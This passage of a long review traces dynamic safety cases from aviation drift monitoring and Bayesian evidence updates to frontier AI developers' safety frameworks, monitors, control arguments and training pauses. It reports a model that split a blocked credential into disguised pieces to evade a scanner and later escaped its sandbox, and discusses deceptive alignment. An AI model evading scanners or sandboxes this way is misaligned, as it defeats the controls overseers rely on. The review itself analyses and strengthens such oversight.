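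### Why a clean record can mislead

The framework is meant to detect practical drift, the gradual departure of everyday operation from the designers' plan. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) credits the theory to Scott Snook, who holds that drift is inevitable however careful the design. Staff find workarounds when technology doesn't work as predicted, procedures turn out to be impractical, or equipment is lacking. Some workarounds bypass protections that the original safety argument relied on.

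For example, an airport that wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway might let the neural network keep steering a little longer after the aircraft strays. Traffic moves faster and nothing bad happens, so the airport relaxes another limit.

When managers relax a safeguard and then see no accidents, they learn little about whether the risk has risen. If the risk of an excursion is one in a million per taxi operation, the chance of 10,000 operations without an excursion is 99%. If the risk rises tenfold, the chance is still 90%.

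Barriers fail much more often than accidents happen, so these failures can reveal drift sooner. But they must still be counted against the original limit, or changing the limit would also remove the evidence of its effect. For example, if the network should disengage at 2 metres and the airport now allows 3, Denney and Pai would still count a disengagement at 3 metres as a failure.

### The 2023 rule for counting events

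In slides from 2023, Denney and colleagues give a simple rule for updating the probability of an event. If the event has happened m times in N runs, its estimated probability is

p = m/N.

Over the next k runs, the expected number of events is

T = kp,

and this becomes the threshold. If the number observed, x, is no higher than T rounded to the nearest whole number, the estimate stays the same. If x is higher, the new estimate is

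p′ = (m + x)/(N + k).

The slides use the letter t for both the threshold and the observed count, which makes the rule hard to follow.

Suppose the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline twice in 10,000 simulated and real runs. The estimate is 2/10,000, so the threshold for the next 5,000 runs is 1. If the aircraft strays four times in those runs, the estimate doubles to 6/15,000, and the threshold for another 5,000 runs becomes 2.

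A threshold equal to the expected number produces many false alarms. If the true rate hasn't changed, the count over 5,000 runs approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of two or more events is

1 − e⁻¹ − e⁻¹ ≈ 26%.

Over four such periods, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. The rule can also miss a real change. If the rate doubles, the chance of seeing no more than one event is still 41%.

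The rule raises the estimate after a high count but doesn't lower it after a low one, so over time chance pushes the estimate up. A higher estimate also raises the threshold, which makes the rule less cautious than it may seem. After the four events, two more in the next 5,000 runs would pass, although this is twice the rate that engineers originally expected. An indicator that adjusts in this way could stop flagging the drift it was meant to detect. To guard against this, the slides recalculate the risk of the final accident after each update and compare it with the fixed target.

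It is also hard to decide how much weight the original estimate deserves. Engineers often start with a probability from a design target, not from a count. They could write one in a million as 1 event in 1,000,000 runs, or as 0.01 events in 10,000. Both give the same p, but if one event then occurs in 5,000 runs, the estimate rises to about 2 in a million in the first case and 67 in a million in the second. Which is right depends on how much evidence supports the target, and the rule doesn't determine that.

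### Adding flight tests to operational results

The method in the 2024 paper uses every result, good or bad. It is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. In Denney and Pai's example, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity starts at 24/32 = 0.75. After the airport relaxes the barrier, it fails four times in ten taxi operations and works six times. The new integrity is

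(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714.

The method also gives a range around each estimate, which narrows as results accumulate. The standard deviation is about 0.075 after the flight tests and 0.069 after the ten operations.

Denney and Pai use the initial range to set the indicator at no more than two failures in ten. This standard is demanding, because a barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would exceed two failures in ten about 47% of the time. Four failures are therefore a reason to investigate but only weak evidence that the barrier has become worse.

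Denney and Pai also raise the estimated probability of hidden runway markings, from 10/200 to 14/210, because the markings must have been hidden each time the barrier failed. With both changes, the probability of an excursion rises by a factor of 1.49, from about 16 to 24 per million.

The two updates are inconsistent, however. The first treats all ten operations as tests of the barrier, while the second assumes that the markings were hidden in only four. If the barrier was needed only four times, it failed every time, and its integrity should fall to 24/36, or 0.667. If it was needed ten times, the probability of hidden markings should rise to 20/210. By a rough calculation, the ratio would be about 1.7 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, instead of 1.49. Updates like these therefore require records of when a safeguard was needed as well as when it failed.

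The initial 16 per million is also well above the target of one per million. Denney and Pai describe their figures as illustrative, and assume that the broad risk category containing the initial figure is the approved level. The first relaxation leaves the risk in the same category, although the ratio shows that it has risen by half. If the airport relaxes emergency braking too, the risk rises to about 240 per million, which is 15 times the initial figure and above the approved level. Even then, the airport would have a 79% chance of seeing no excursion in 1,000 taxi operations under these conditions.

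This is the framework's main advantage over counting accidents, but engineers have to trust the model that connects barriers to accidents. If low sun confuses both the neural network and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes, the two would tend to fail together, and a calculation that treated them as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of an excursion. Denney and colleagues wrote on one slide that "the goal is insight, not numbers", and the 2023 slides list dependencies between barriers as a planned extension. The 2024 prototype also passes only average values through the model, so the final risk appears without its uncertainty.

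### Three million uneventful operations

Operational data alone can rarely confirm that a system meets a very low risk target. If an accident has never happened, dividing accidents by operations gives an estimated risk of zero, which is almost certainly too low. Statisticians instead calculate how high the true risk could be before an accident-free record would be surprising.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain the usual standard of 95% confidence. It means that if the risk were above the limit p, the chance of seeing no accident in n operations would be at most 5%:

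(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p, this requires n to be about 3/p. A target of one excursion per million taxi operations therefore requires about three million operations without an excursion. An airport with 1,000 operations a day would need more than eight years to reach that number. If one excursion happened during that period, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million operations.

The problem is harder for road vehicles, because human drivers in the US cause only about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. According to a presentation by Strigini (2021), that would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25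 miles per hour. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had described the same limit for software in 1993.

Evidence from before deployment can reduce the requirement, but it is hard to turn design reviews and simulations into a probability for every possible level of risk. Zhao and colleagues warn that people often choose these probabilities for mathematical convenience, which adds unjustified assumptions. When there are few or no accidents to correct them, these assumptions can determine the result.

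Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the risk is below some very low level ε. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs that agrees with this statement. If there have been no accidents, the worst case is that the risk is either exactly ε or just above the limit p. With initial confidence θ, the confidence after n clean operations is

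θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the taxiing aircraft, let p be one in a million and ε one in 100 million. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 755,000 clean operations to reach 95%. One who starts with 50% needs almost three million, so a weak initial belief barely reduces the number needed. For road vehicles, the same calculation reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicles are 100 times safer than required.

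Bishop and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, for example that a fleet has a 90% chance of no accidents in the next year. A company could start with a few vehicles and add more as the accident-free record grows, while keeping the risk over the coming period below an agreed limit. This may be enough to decide whether the vehicles can operate for another year, though it doesn't establish that they meet the long-term target.

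### Old evidence and missing details

These calculations assume that each new run is comparable to the earlier ones. Denney and Pai's update gives all 32 flight tests full weight, although the tests took place before the airport relaxed the barrier. The old results keep the estimate at 0.714, even though the relaxed barrier worked in only 60% of operations.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much old evidence should count in new conditions. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the worst case consistent with this belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. This method wouldn't justify reusing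 the old flight tests, because it requires a good reason to think the new conditions are no worse, and the airport had deliberately weakened the barrier.

Operational data that omits details can be just as misleading. A safety monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, but a simple log may record both as "failure". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that the missing distinction has no effect until a failure occurs, but can then greatly change how much further evidence is needed. In one of their examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the calculation distinguishes the two kinds of mistake, and roughly a thousandth of that if it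 doesn't.

When the assessor knows less at the start, no amount of further success is enough. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor would never make a certain kind of mistake, then a single mistake of that kind may mean that the monitor isn't good.

Salako and Muhammad also consider what happens if successive decisions aren't independent. Ten taxi operations on one clear evening may amount to little more than one test. When the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises as the clean record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A long run of successes could mean that the system is safe, or that it has met only easy conditions. Denney and Pai accept that their own model, which treats operations as independent, may be suitable only at the beginning.

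### From colours to opinions

When one piece of evidence changes, engineers also have to work out how the change affects the claims that depend on it. The 2023 slides use simple rules for this, marking goals green, orange or red. For example, a goal is orange if some of its sub-goals are orange and none is red.

Colours are easy to read but hide how doubts add up. Suppose that green means 95% confidence and a goal needs ten independent sub-goals to be true. If all ten are green, the goal is green, even though the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

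Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that separates doubt from ignorance. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are

belief = r/(r + s + 2),
disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With five favourable and five unfavourable, belief and disbelief are both 0.42 and uncertainty is 0.17. A single probability of 50% could describe either situation, but an engineer should collect more data in the first and may already have a problem in the second.

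Herd and colleagues use the example of software that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In testing before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 for the claim that the software performs well enough. They then increase the uncertainty because the test images may not represent real roads.

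During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half the cones within a set distance. If two frames in ten are violations, the opinion about that period is 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty.

Simply adding these ten results to the test results would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and colleagues consider this too slow for a safety warning, so they add a penalty. After combining the evidence, they move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest frames. If the share moved were equal to that disbelief, belief would drop to about 0.80.

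The method was tested in a driving simulator. When cones hid one another and the software missed several, belief in the claim dropped quickly and then recovered slowly. In a section without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night provided too little data, so considerable uncertainty remained. These results show that the method behaves as its designers intended, but not that it gives the right level of confidence, because the calculated confidence wasn't compared with later failures.

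The penalty also means that belief is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the software succeeds. If one frame in every ten is a violation, counting frames would give a steady success rate of about 90%. With the penalty, and the same assumption about the share moved, belief would keep falling even though the software had not become any worse. It would drop below 0.5 within eight periods, or 80 frames, if the claim started with all the test evidence behind it.

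The monitor can also be too lenient. A frame in which the software misses four out of ten cones still counts as a success and raises confidence in the software, even though it found 96% of cones in testing. The vehicle safety standard UL 4600 links such indicators to claims, but according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, a claim can be false even while its indicator is satisfied. In the simulator, the position of every cone is known, but on a real road the monitor would need another way to detect a missed cone.

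Herd and colleagues see their method, which gives quick warnings about individual claims, as a complement to Denney and Pai's, which calculates the overall risk. To keep operators from reacting to every fluctuation, they suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. That would reduce false alarms but lose some of the speed the penalty was meant to provide.

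## Frontier AI researchers adopt the safety case, 2023 to 2024

Most systems in earlier research on dynamic safety cases did narrow tasks, such as steering along a runway or following another truck. A frontier AI model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft letters, and its developer may release it to millions of people for many different uses. In 2023 the companies building these models began publishing rules for when a model would be too dangerous to release or train further. Researchers then turned to safety cases to explain why a model that met such rules should count as safe.

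### Capability thresholds in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorts the company's Claude models into AI Safety Levels, which are loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards in place.

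The company would test for this after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also credits better training methods. It set the warning point at about a sixth of the level that worried it. If that level were 600 units, for example, the warning point would be 100. A model that passed at 99 units would next be tested at 396, still below 600. Anthropic would also repeat the tests every three months, because new tools and further training can improve a model between these increases.

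OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which staff rated four kinds of risk from low to critical: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. It recorded the ratings in a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard". It later replaced the scorecard with reports on capabilities and safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

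These rules resemble the update rules of a dynamic safety case because a measurement triggers an action. But like the objectives in DO-178B, they leave most of the argument unstated. Even if a model scores below every threshold, someone still has to explain why the thresholds are in the right places.

Anthropic expected to need such an explanation for more powerful models. For level 4, it suggested an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) noted that Google DeepMind had also included safety cases in its plans. AISI announced its own research on safety cases, using the Ministry of Defence's definition. It thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time, but that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced ones.

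### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sets out what such an argument might contain. The safety case must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period, the "deployment window", is below a limit such as 0.1%. The developer defines the whole system, including the staff and software around the models, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Finally, it examines smaller parts of the system separately and asks what could go wrong when they interact.

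Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument and compare them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The last column gives an example of how each kind of argument might fail after release.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | The robber | How it might fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | The robber is an infant. | New tools make the system more capable. |
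| Control | Restrictions prevent it from causing one. | The robber is in jail. | Users find a way around the restrictions. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves well. | The robber does not steal. | An unfamiliar request leads to bad behaviour. |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure. | The advisers turn out to be unreliable. |

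They expected developers to rely on inability first and move down the table as models became more powerful. To argue inability, experts think of ways people could use the model to cause harm. They then design safer "proxy tasks" that the model should be able to do if it could help cause that harm. Before testing the model, they fine-tune it by training it further on examples of how to do these tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it can't cause the harm.

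Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied this to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. One of their claims is that the model can't help someone without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The proxy tasks are hacking exercises that require finding a hidden string of text. A low score supports the claim only if the exercises predict real attacks well and the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

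Clymer and colleagues, citing Haddon-Cave's proposal, recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against a developer's model to counter the developer's bias towards it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. Neither objection shows that it would be a mistake to use a risk case alongside a safety case.

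### What the safety case covers and when it is due

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., October 2024) described more broadly how companies and governments could use safety cases. Each safety case states an objective and a scope (the conditions under which it holds), along with the usual argument and evidence. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or the company's leaders make the decision. The case can draw on the company's capability thresholds, but it must also justify them.

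The main decision a safety case informs is whether to release the model. Buhl and colleagues suggest sketching the case while planning a training run, so that the developer can find gaps while it can still change the model. A safety case could also inform the decision to start training. Clymer and colleagues also focus on release, including use inside the company, and say their framework could be adapted to decisions about further training.

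Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, think this focus is too narrow. In their view, frontier AI researchers tend to call a model safe because its developer found no problems when testing it, whereas an aircraft's safety also rests on decisions made throughout its design. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who discuss the whole life of a system, though only briefly.

Buhl and colleagues also give an example objective, which is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million. Confirming this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. The case therefore depends almost entirely on indirect evidence, such as capability tests and expert judgement. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably.

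### Updating after release

All of these works expected developers to reconsider their conclusions after release, but they had different events and responses in mind.

| Source | What prompts another look | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A released model turns out to be more capable than earlier tests showed. | Anthropic stops supplying new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks. |
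| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff observe misuse or discover a better way to prompt the model. | Staff propose a new risk rating and leaders decide, with a fast track for urgent cases. |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | The deployment window ends, or evidence undermines the case. | Regulators reassess the system before extending the window, or its certification ends immediately. |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | A review date arrives, or a trigger occurs, such as a new way around the safeguards. | The developer updates the safety case. |
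| Goemans and colleagues, 2024 | Monitoring reveals a new kind of cyberattack. | The developer revises the case and, in an emergency, takes the system offline. |

Buhl and colleagues describe something close to the assurance variables of the 2015 proposal. If the safety case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, they want the developer to track the actual share after release. They also sketch an expiry condition, under which the case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for further training with up to 10% of the original computation. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer needs a new case. A developer can easily measure its own further training, but it is much harder to tell when prompting has improved by a year's worth, because someone has to forecast the improvement and then find a way to measure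 it.

They left for further research when and how developers should update a safety case after release, and suggested looking for lessons in software and self-driving vehicles. They also didn't specify details of their triggers, such as how far the refusal rate may fall before someone must act, or whether the model should stay available in the meantime. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024) brought the term into this field, but its content is not reported here.

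Goemans and colleagues call for a written procedure for revising the safety case and another for emergencies. They also say their plan could fail if a new kind of attack causes harm before anyone responds, or if the company doesn't withdraw a product because it has strong incentives to keep it available. Better monitoring might help with the first problem, but the second depends on who has the authority to shut the model down.

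### Why the snapshot assumption is weaker for a model

An aircraft's safety case also goes out of date, but its owner usually knows what the aircraft is for, who will fly it and what equipment it carries. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about how people will use it. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that pre-release tests can't anticipate every kind of failure, partly because the possible uses are so varied.

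The number of users also matters. Suppose one conversation in 10 million leads a model to do something dangerous. A test of 100,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Users also search for weaknesses on purpose, and Clymer and colleagues point out that users together may put more effort into this than the testers did.

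Developers also don't know everything a model can do when they release it. One success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or poor training examples. In its 2023 tests of autonomy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved. Even under this cautious rule, a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten tries about 60% of the time. A user who later found a better method could reveal an ability that the model already had when it was approved, which would mean the safety case had been wrong from the start.

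People can also make an unchanged model more capable by giving it new tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated how much extra computation in the original training would have produced the same improvement. In one example, researchers taught a small language model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training. Toolformer then outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics.

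Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. These estimates are rough, because they rely on other researchers' results and many of the gains apply only to certain tasks. But if a gain of this size affected a dangerous ability and appeared after testing, it could use up most of the sixfold margin in Anthropic's policy. A safety case can therefore stop being valid even if the model itself doesn't change. Davidson and colleagues recommend adding safeguards before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous.

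Even if the model, its tools and its users stayed the same, experts might change their minds about the risk. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative" and expected to keep refining them. In 2024 AISI reported wide disagreement about how likely severe risks were and whether particular safety methods worked. Goemans and colleagues add that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer could unknowingly leave them out of its analysis. The risk from a model also depends on the rest of the world. Anthropic measured this risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model could move to a lower safety level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

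In one respect, though, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to keep under review than an aircraft. The developer can monitor how people use it, add safeguards for everyone at once and withdraw it within hours. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because other people can then copy and modify the model, and nobody can recall every copy. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model may need more foresight, since revising the case later can't withdraw the model.

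## Frontier AI safety cases that change during training and use, 2025 to 2026

Most safety cases that researchers proposed for frontier AI in 2024 were meant to help developers decide whether to release a finished model. By 2026 developers were also seeing dangerous behaviour in models they hadn't released, both during training and when their own staff used them. A safety case written just before release comes too late to address these risks, so developers have to start it earlier and revise it during training.

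### Safety engineers ask for a longer argument

In 2025 Habli and colleagues at the University of York published the BIG argument, an approach to AI safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects the technical, social and ethical sides of the argument. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as accounting for the setting in which people use the system. The setting affects when a case needs updating. If a hospital and a bank build services on the same model, they need different safety cases, and a change in how the hospital works can undermine its case without affecting the bank's. The three qualities describe a good argument, but they don't specify when a developer should revise it.

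Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a model's whole life. They object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of a model's development affect each other. They also warn that a document written at the end to justify a release could become the kind of "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised in military aviation.

Their alternative is an example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe in its operational context. The argument covers two dangers. One is that the model gives people information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. Each danger has separate claims about the controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons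 information, the controls include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests, verifying users and monitoring what the model writes.

If monitoring after release revealed that users were obtaining weapons information, engineers could use this layout to work back through the earlier controls and find which had failed. However, the diagram's results are placeholders such as "X%", and it has no thresholds or update rules, so the safety case it shows is not dynamic even though it covers the system's whole life.

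Feakins and colleagues also reject Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that developers could eventually turn their safety arguments into fixed standards, because they think this would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases worth using. Rushby's hybrid, in which each developer adapts a shared template, is a possible compromise.

### Templates for systems that keep changing

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for safety cases. The team, mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types that a developer can combine, and accepts that the types overlap. One of the team's four patterns covers systems that change after approval.

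Besides the late discovery of a model's abilities, they give other reasons why ordinary safety cases work poorly for AI. There may be no correct answers to test a model against, so testers often have to argue that it is no worse than what people used before. And a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Suppose such a system agreed with a human panel on 95 of 100 past tenders, and the supplier then replaced the underlying language model. The 95% figure would describe a model the government no longer used, and officials might not know about the change. A dynamic safety case would list the model version as an assumption and require a new comparison with the panel whenever the version changed.

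Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools for managing these changes. Developers would use a "Builder" to add new test and monitoring results to the safety case. A government body or accredited third party would use a "Validator" to check that the evidence was authentic and the controls still worked. A "Registry" would store the verified versions. This would help answer an old objection to frequent revision, that nobody can tell which version reviewers have approved.

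A tender system is a relatively easy test of this approach, because officials can keep comparing its scores with those of human panels. They have no similar comparison for a claim that a frontier model can't contribute to a catastrophe.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI went through a full cycle of revision in 2026, although the cycle did not involve a published safety case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can work unattended for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the result.

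OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed as low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

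The replay was a fairly lenient test, because OpenAI had already studied what went wrong in those tasks. The company describes changes to the model and its safeguards, but none to a written argument. Such an argument would have helped staff find which other decisions relied on the tests that missed these failures.

A larger interruption followed in August, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons for the interruption: an incident involving Hugging Face, a company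 that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the monitored activity.

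The burden of proof is placed correctly, since doubt leads to a pause. But the two periods add up to an hour, which is about how long the long-running model from July took to find a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. A monitor might have stopped the escape if it had detected the attempt early, but would have been too late if it had detected only the escape itself.

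OpenAI said at the time that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause. Outsiders could judge that claim better if both companies published the arguments and evidence behind their decisions.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

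OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. The company wrote that developers should have to set out their safety evidence in a structured document before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this document would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

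Chinese news reports give more details. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The main safeguards work as follows:

1. The training team writes the case before a run starts or continues.
2. A different team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
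3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all the related runs.

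*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) also reports the vetoes and automatic pauses. Both sources describe the guidelines as requirements, but OpenAI presents them as initial guidelines that it expects to change. The company has begun to apply them internally.

Of the safeguards, the fifth is most like an update rule from the 2015 proposal. It applies when the argument is in doubt, even if no model has misbehaved. For example, if a researcher finds a hole in the sandbox software, every safety case that relies on that software loses part of its support. To find those cases quickly, the company needs a record of which claims depend on the sandbox.

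The fourth safeguard is weaker than it may sound, because a tired engineer could acknowledge an alert after five minutes and prevent the automatic pause without resolving the alert or even knowing what had happened. Under the August procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity themselves if they can't rule out a serious problem, which partly fills this gap.

杨 also reports a recommendation that developers be able to identify everything that later used a misaligned model, so they can undo the effects of its output. For instance, if the model had written training data for a second model, developers would need to review the second model's safety case as well. Kelly and McDermid traced damage through an argument, and this recommendation extends the tracing to the systems themselves.

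After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by changing parts of the training or repeating parts of the model's work. OpenAI would then publish the findings and the improvements it had made. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also organises the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues recommend than to a single check before release.

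### Regular reports at Anthropic and approvals at Google DeepMind

Anthropic revises its assessments on a schedule. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

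In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The version of the policy that took effect in July has separate sections on the timing of the reports, redactions and external review.

Scheduled reviews don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. But if an assumption failed the day after a report and nothing else prompted a review, up to six months could pass before the next one. A developer needs both regular reviews, which can catch gradual changes, and triggers for urgent problems.

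Google DeepMind relies more explicitly on safety cases. Its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model's abilities could bring severe risks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would make a model that reached one of these levels generally available only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case, which the company would then keep reviewing and updating. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September the company extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of some models. A model's own developers are often its first heavy users, so this covers a period that a review at release would miss.

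In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to some areas of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. One concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

### The four steps in current practice

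These companies now do part of each step in the 2015 proposal. The last column below covers OpenAI's approach as the company and the press have described it. OpenAI may have stricter internal rules.

| Step | Current practice | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | OpenAI asks a dissenter to look for holes in the case. Google DeepMind tracks some abilities before they become critical. | A list linking each doubt to something that staff can measure |
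| Monitor | OpenAI looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. | Thresholds attached to particular claims in the safety case |
| Analyse | OpenAI investigates the causes of incidents. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports. | A rule for how far a finding should lower confidence in a claim |
| Respond | OpenAI pauses runs and adds safeguards. Google DeepMind updates safety cases after release. | The evidence needed to resume a paused run |

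Analysis is the least developed step. An investigation can explain why a model misbehaved without identifying which of the safety case's claims depended on it behaving well. OpenAI's alerts also concern kinds of behaviour, such as stealing data, but a safety case can fail without any such behaviour, for example if a model becomes better at biology than its developer had assumed.

### When a claim of inability weakens

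In this invented example, a developer is training a model with reinforcement learning. The developer's safety case claims that the model can't break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The developer counts this claim as true if the model succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts on a practice network.

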